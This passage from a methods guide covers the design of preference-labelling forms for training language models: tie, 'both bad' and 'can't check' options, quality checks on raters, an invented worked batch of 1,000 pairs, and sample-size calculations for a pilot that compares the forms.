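How often people choose an option also depends on which other options the form offers. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, gave each of 360 people one of six forms for improving either news summaries or photo colors. Every form had an "I don't know" option. People ranking summaries used it about six times as often when the form didn't allow ties. For photos, the difference between the same two forms was not significant. A team that offers "can't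 check" without "about equal" may therefore record many ties as "can't check".

### What a single list loses

The *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines give the example of a user who asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets the date and city right. Under the guidelines, annotators should prefer the response that names Spain, because the winner is what the user asked for.

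A strict rater might find both responses unacceptable, since both contain false statements. If one list offers "A", "B", "tie", "both bad" and "unsure", that rater can record either the errors or the preference for Spain, but not both. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* uses such a list, and the merged "both bad / cannot judge" option in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* loses even more information.

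With separate questions, the rater marks both answers unacceptable and still prefers Spain. Some raters may resist comparing two bad answers. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) told people comparing screen designs to treat a flawed design as a starting point they would have to fix. A similar question could help here, such as "Which answer would you rather correct?"

Guidelines also need examples from near the boundaries, since raters seldom need help with easy cases.

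| Reply | Borderline example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can't check | Two answers about lithium and ibuprofen cite journals that the rater can't open | A specialist could settle it. If one quick search would settle it, the rater should search. |
| Acceptable | Cooked rice keeps three to four days, with no mention of a closed container | The answer is incomplete, but following it is reasonably safe |
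| Not acceptable | Cooked rice keeps "about a week", with good advice on containers | The answer is wrong on the point that the user asked about |
| About equal | Both answers give the same advice, one as a list and one as a sentence | The rater sees a difference but can't say why the user would care |
| Slightly better | Both answers give the same advice, and one adds that the rice should cool quickly | The tip is useful, but the other answer works without it |

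Annotators will probably need the most practice at telling acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it knows about a user, two people marked every acceptable reply in 400 situations. At least one of them found no acceptable reply in 46 situations, and both found none in 20 of those. So they disagreed on more than half of the situations that one of them would have called "both flawed".

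Comparing two answers can also change how raters judge each one on its own. *SAM Audio* (2025), a report on a model that isolates sounds in recordings, notes that raters scored a recording lower when they heard it beside a better one. Raters may likewise fail an adequate answer because the other one is excellent. Keeping two reference answers in view, one just above the passing line and one just below, should partly correct this, though that is an inference.

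### A batch of 1,000 pairs

The counts below are invented for a batch in which every rater answers honestly. Raters can't check 100 of the pairs. They find both answers acceptable in 540 pairs, only one acceptable in 210 pairs, and neither acceptable in 150.

| Outcome | Pairs | Stored, with the reason | Enters the pairwise loss | Goes to an expert | Two-button form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't check, lacks knowledge | 60 | Abstention | Nothing yet | 60 | 60 winners |
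| Can't check, lacks time or a source | 25 | Abstention | Nothing yet | 0 | 25 winners |
| Can't check, request unclear | 15 | Abstention | Nothing | 0 | 15 winners |
| Both acceptable, one better | 380 | Winner, strength, two passes | 380 wins | 0 | 380 winners |
| Both acceptable, about equal | 160 | Tie, two passes | 160 ties, t = 0.5 | 0 | 160 winners |
| One acceptable | 210 | Winner, strength, one pass, one fail | 210 wins | 0 | 210 winners |
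| Neither acceptable, one better | 90 | Winner, strength, two fails | 90 wins | 0 | 90 winners |
| Neither acceptable, about equal | 60 | Tie, two fails | 60 ties, t = 0.5 | 0 | 60 winners |
| Total | 1,000 | | 680 wins, 220 ties | 60 | 1,000 winners |

Raters call 390 of the 680 winners clearly better and 290 slightly better, and the developer can give the slight ones less weight. The 25 pairs that lacked time or a source go to another rater with more time and more sources. If an ordinary label costs $1 and an expert label costs $10, the 60 expert labels add $600 to a $1,000 bill.

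The two-button form records 1,000 winners, and the file doesn't show which 320 came from raters with no preference. Suppose the longer answer wins 374 of the 680 real preferences, or 55%. If raters without a preference pick the longer answer 80% of the time, it wins another 256 pairs and its share rises to 63%.

If raters press "both bad" whenever neither answer is acceptable, the single list would record 590 winners, 160 ties, 150 "both bad" votes and 100 "unsure" votes. It would lose 90 real preferences, or 13% of all real preferences, and would not show which answers were acceptable in the other 750 pairs that raters could check. The four questions give a verdict on each of the 1,800 answers in the 900 checkable pairs, with 1,290 passes and 510 fails. A developer can use these verdicts in a loss for single answers.

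If a rater marks only one answer as acceptable but prefers the other, or calls the two equal, the software should automatically send the rater back to the acceptability question.

### Checks during the work

Only 22% of the papers reviewed by Mei and colleagues described a procedure for ensuring the quality of judgments, and 6% described filtering out poor ones. The checks below need a few hidden pairs per rater and some extra columns in the file.

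| Check | What it can reveal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Identical and reworded pairs | Invented preferences | Direct for food, inference for text |
| Pairs with a known winner | Ties pressed to avoid reading | Inference |
| Repeated pairs | Verdicts that don't last | Direct |
| Each rater's share of ties and skips | Raters who understand an option differently | Direct |
| Fixed reference pairs and dated labels | Standards that change over time | Direct for the drift, inference for the remedy |

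A pair of identical texts will catch only raters who aren't reading, because anyone who reads them soon notices that they match. Most of these pairs should therefore say the same thing in different words. A rater who picks a winner may be inventing a preference or may have found one wording clearer, so the rate at which raters pick winners is more useful for comparing forms than for disciplining individuals.

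The two responses in a known-winner pair need to differ moderately, such as by one wrong step in a calculation. Suppose careful raters call such pairs equal 10% of the time. Out of 20 pairs, a careful rater has about a 1% chance of calling six or more equal, while someone who presses "about equal" half the time has a 98% chance. Six is therefore a reasonable threshold for talking to the rater.

Coyne argues that an answer key is a suitable check on raters who apply the designers' own standard, and that agreement between raters is a sensible check both on those raters and on questions of plain fact. Neither check suits raters who represent a population with varied tastes.

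Tie rates differ widely even among specialists. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts in traditional Chinese painting made 3,060 comparisons each, and their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Experts who chose more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper interprets this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences. That is plausible, but there were only 15 experts, in three groups that judged different kinds of painting.

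A team should also wait for enough labels before reacting to a rater's tie rate. If the true rate is 22%, the observed rate will usually be between 10% and 34% after 50 pairs, and between 18% and 26% after 500. Occasional reversals are also normal. The same painting experts judged 30 pairs twice, with at least ten others in between, and repeated their verdict 78% to 93% of the time.

Close pairs should get more raters than clear ones. In the batch above, the team could send the 220 ties and 290 slight preferences to two more raters each, along with a random tenth of the 390 clear preferences to check for confident mistakes by the first rater. That makes 2,098 labels in total, compared with 3,000 if three people rate every pair. Three raters are usually enough for a majority. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, three raters judged 720 comparisons, and only 17 had no majority.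 The file should keep the individual labels so that split votes can be told apart from agreed ties.

The team should record the date and form version with every label. "Both are bad" votes rose on Arena even for unchanged models, so the team should also show the same 50 or so reference pairs each month to raters who have not seen them before. If the failure rate on those pairs rises, the standard or the group of raters has changed.

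### Limits on ties

A cap is the crudest way to prevent lazy ties. The *MAUVE* study allowed ties on only 10% of its comparisons. If the team applied the same cap to the 900 pairs that raters could check, raters would have to name a winner in 130 of the 220 pairs that they found equal. A cap also penalizes a rater who happens to receive many close pairs.

It seems better to make a tie take as much effort as a winner. Tired raters will choose ties to save effort if only winners require a written reason, and they will guess if only abstentions do. Requiring a short reason for every answer avoids both problems. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required one to three sentences for each choice, and its guidelines told raters to read both reports in full before comparing them. A minimum reading time also helps prevent hasty ties,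 though it can't ensure that raters read. This advice is inference, since no experiment has compared capping ties with requiring equal effort.

Too few ties can also be a warning. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* required its automated judge to pass a pilot before the full evaluation, and one condition was that the judge had not replaced ties with forced choices.

### When forced choice is the better form

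Extra questions take time. In *SAM Audio*, raters needed about two minutes per item to score two recordings and compare them, against one minute for the comparison alone. Paying for skips also means a fixed budget buys fewer usable labels, as *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out.

Suppose the team only wants to know which of two models people prefer. Let d be the share of pairs in which raters have a preference, and let them flip a coin on the rest. The flips shrink the better model's lead over 50% to d times its true size. The number of labels needed grows with one over the square of the lead, so the information per pair is

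two buttons: proportional to d²

with tie and skip options: proportional to d

The longer form is therefore more efficient only if it takes less than 1/d times as long as the two-button form. In the invented batch, d is 0.68, so the limit is 1.47 times as long. A form that doubles the time, as in the audio tests, is less efficient than the two-button form on this narrow task.

But most of that extra time probably goes to judging each answer separately. A tie button alone adds a few seconds, so a team with a small budget should drop the acceptability question before it drops the tie. The calculation holds only if raters break ties at random, not by length.

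The other argument for forced choice is that people who see two answers as equal may still lean the right way. It rests mainly on pairs with equal scores. Both the *HelpSteer2-Preference* raters of Wang and colleagues and the automated judge that Landesberg tested often picked a winner from such pairs when they compared the answers directly. But this doesn't show that people who call two answers equal after comparing them still have a useful leaning, and Chen and colleagues found no sign of one in forced labels on near-equal summaries.

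A team that keeps forced choice should at least add a strength scale whose lowest grade reads "no real difference, I picked one because I had to". It can then treat those labels as ties, or check whether they predict what other raters choose. Unlike the lowest grade in *Llama 2*, this one should not also cover "unsure", so raters who are unsure still need a way to skip. Forced choice is least risky when raters report their own preferences, as in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, which used a four-point scale without a neutral option. People rarely lack the knowledge to say which design they like.

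### A pilot that compares the forms

None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read had calculated in advance how many judgments it needed. The median sample was 170. According to Lee, if the better of two models wins a share 0.5 + δ of decisive labels, a study needs about 2.63/δ² of them for a 90% chance of detecting the lead. With 170 decisive labels, a study has that chance only if the split is about 62 to 38 or wider.

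Comparing two forms takes more labels, because both shares are uncertain. For shares p and q, the number of decisive labels needed on each form is

n = 10.5 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where 10.5 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 90% power. In the invented batch, the longer answer wins 63% of the labels on two buttons and 55% on the longer form, which gives n = 790.

Two corrections raise this number. First, labels from the same rater are correlated. If that correlation is 0.02 and each rater judges 35 ordinary pairs, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 34 × 0.02, or 1.68, to about 1,330. Second, raters name a winner in only 68% of replies on the longer form, so that form needs about 1,950 judgments. At 35 per rater, that requires 56 raters, so recruiting 60 per form leaves some room.

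The team randomly assigns each rater to one form and shows both groups the same 600 pairs, with five raters judging each pair on each form. Every rater sees 35 ordinary pairs, ten with a known winner and five that are identical or reworded. Instructions, pay and the required reason must be the same for both groups. This takes 6,000 judgments. A third group, with only a tie button added to its form, would take another 3,000 but would show which of the new questions made the difference.

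The most informative pairs have a known winner but look equal to most raters on the longer form. Suppose there are 40 such pairs and the other group has made 200 forced choices on them. By Lee's formula, that is enough to detect a true success rate of about 61% or more. The thresholds below are judgments that a team could reasonably change, but only before it sees the data.

| Result | Decision |
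|---|---|
| On those pairs, forced choices find the winner at least 60% of the time | Keep forced choice, with a strength scale |
| On those pairs, forced choices are right about half the time | Add the tie option |
| The longer answer wins at least five points more often on two buttons, including on pairs whose known winner is shorter | Add the tie option, because raters break ties by habit |
| Raters call more than a fifth of the pairs with a plain error equal | Correct the instructions or the pay, then repeat the pilot |
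| On specialist pairs, forced choices are right about half the time and the other group mostly can't check | Keep the question about checking, at least for those topics |

A pilot of this size compares labels, not trained models. Kern and colleagues trained each classifier on 6,750 labels and tested it on labels from all five forms. A team that has the resources to train classifiers should test them the same way, because the measured accuracy depended on which form had supplied the test labels.

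Automated judges need their own pilot. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task. Median agreement beyond chance was 0.91 when a model repeated one version and 0.76 when the version changed. Requesting a confidence score raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points, so adding "How strongly?" to a judge's prompt could change which answer it picks. The share varied nearly twice as much across the models' 12 versions as across the five forms people had used, so a form that works well for human raters may not suit a model.
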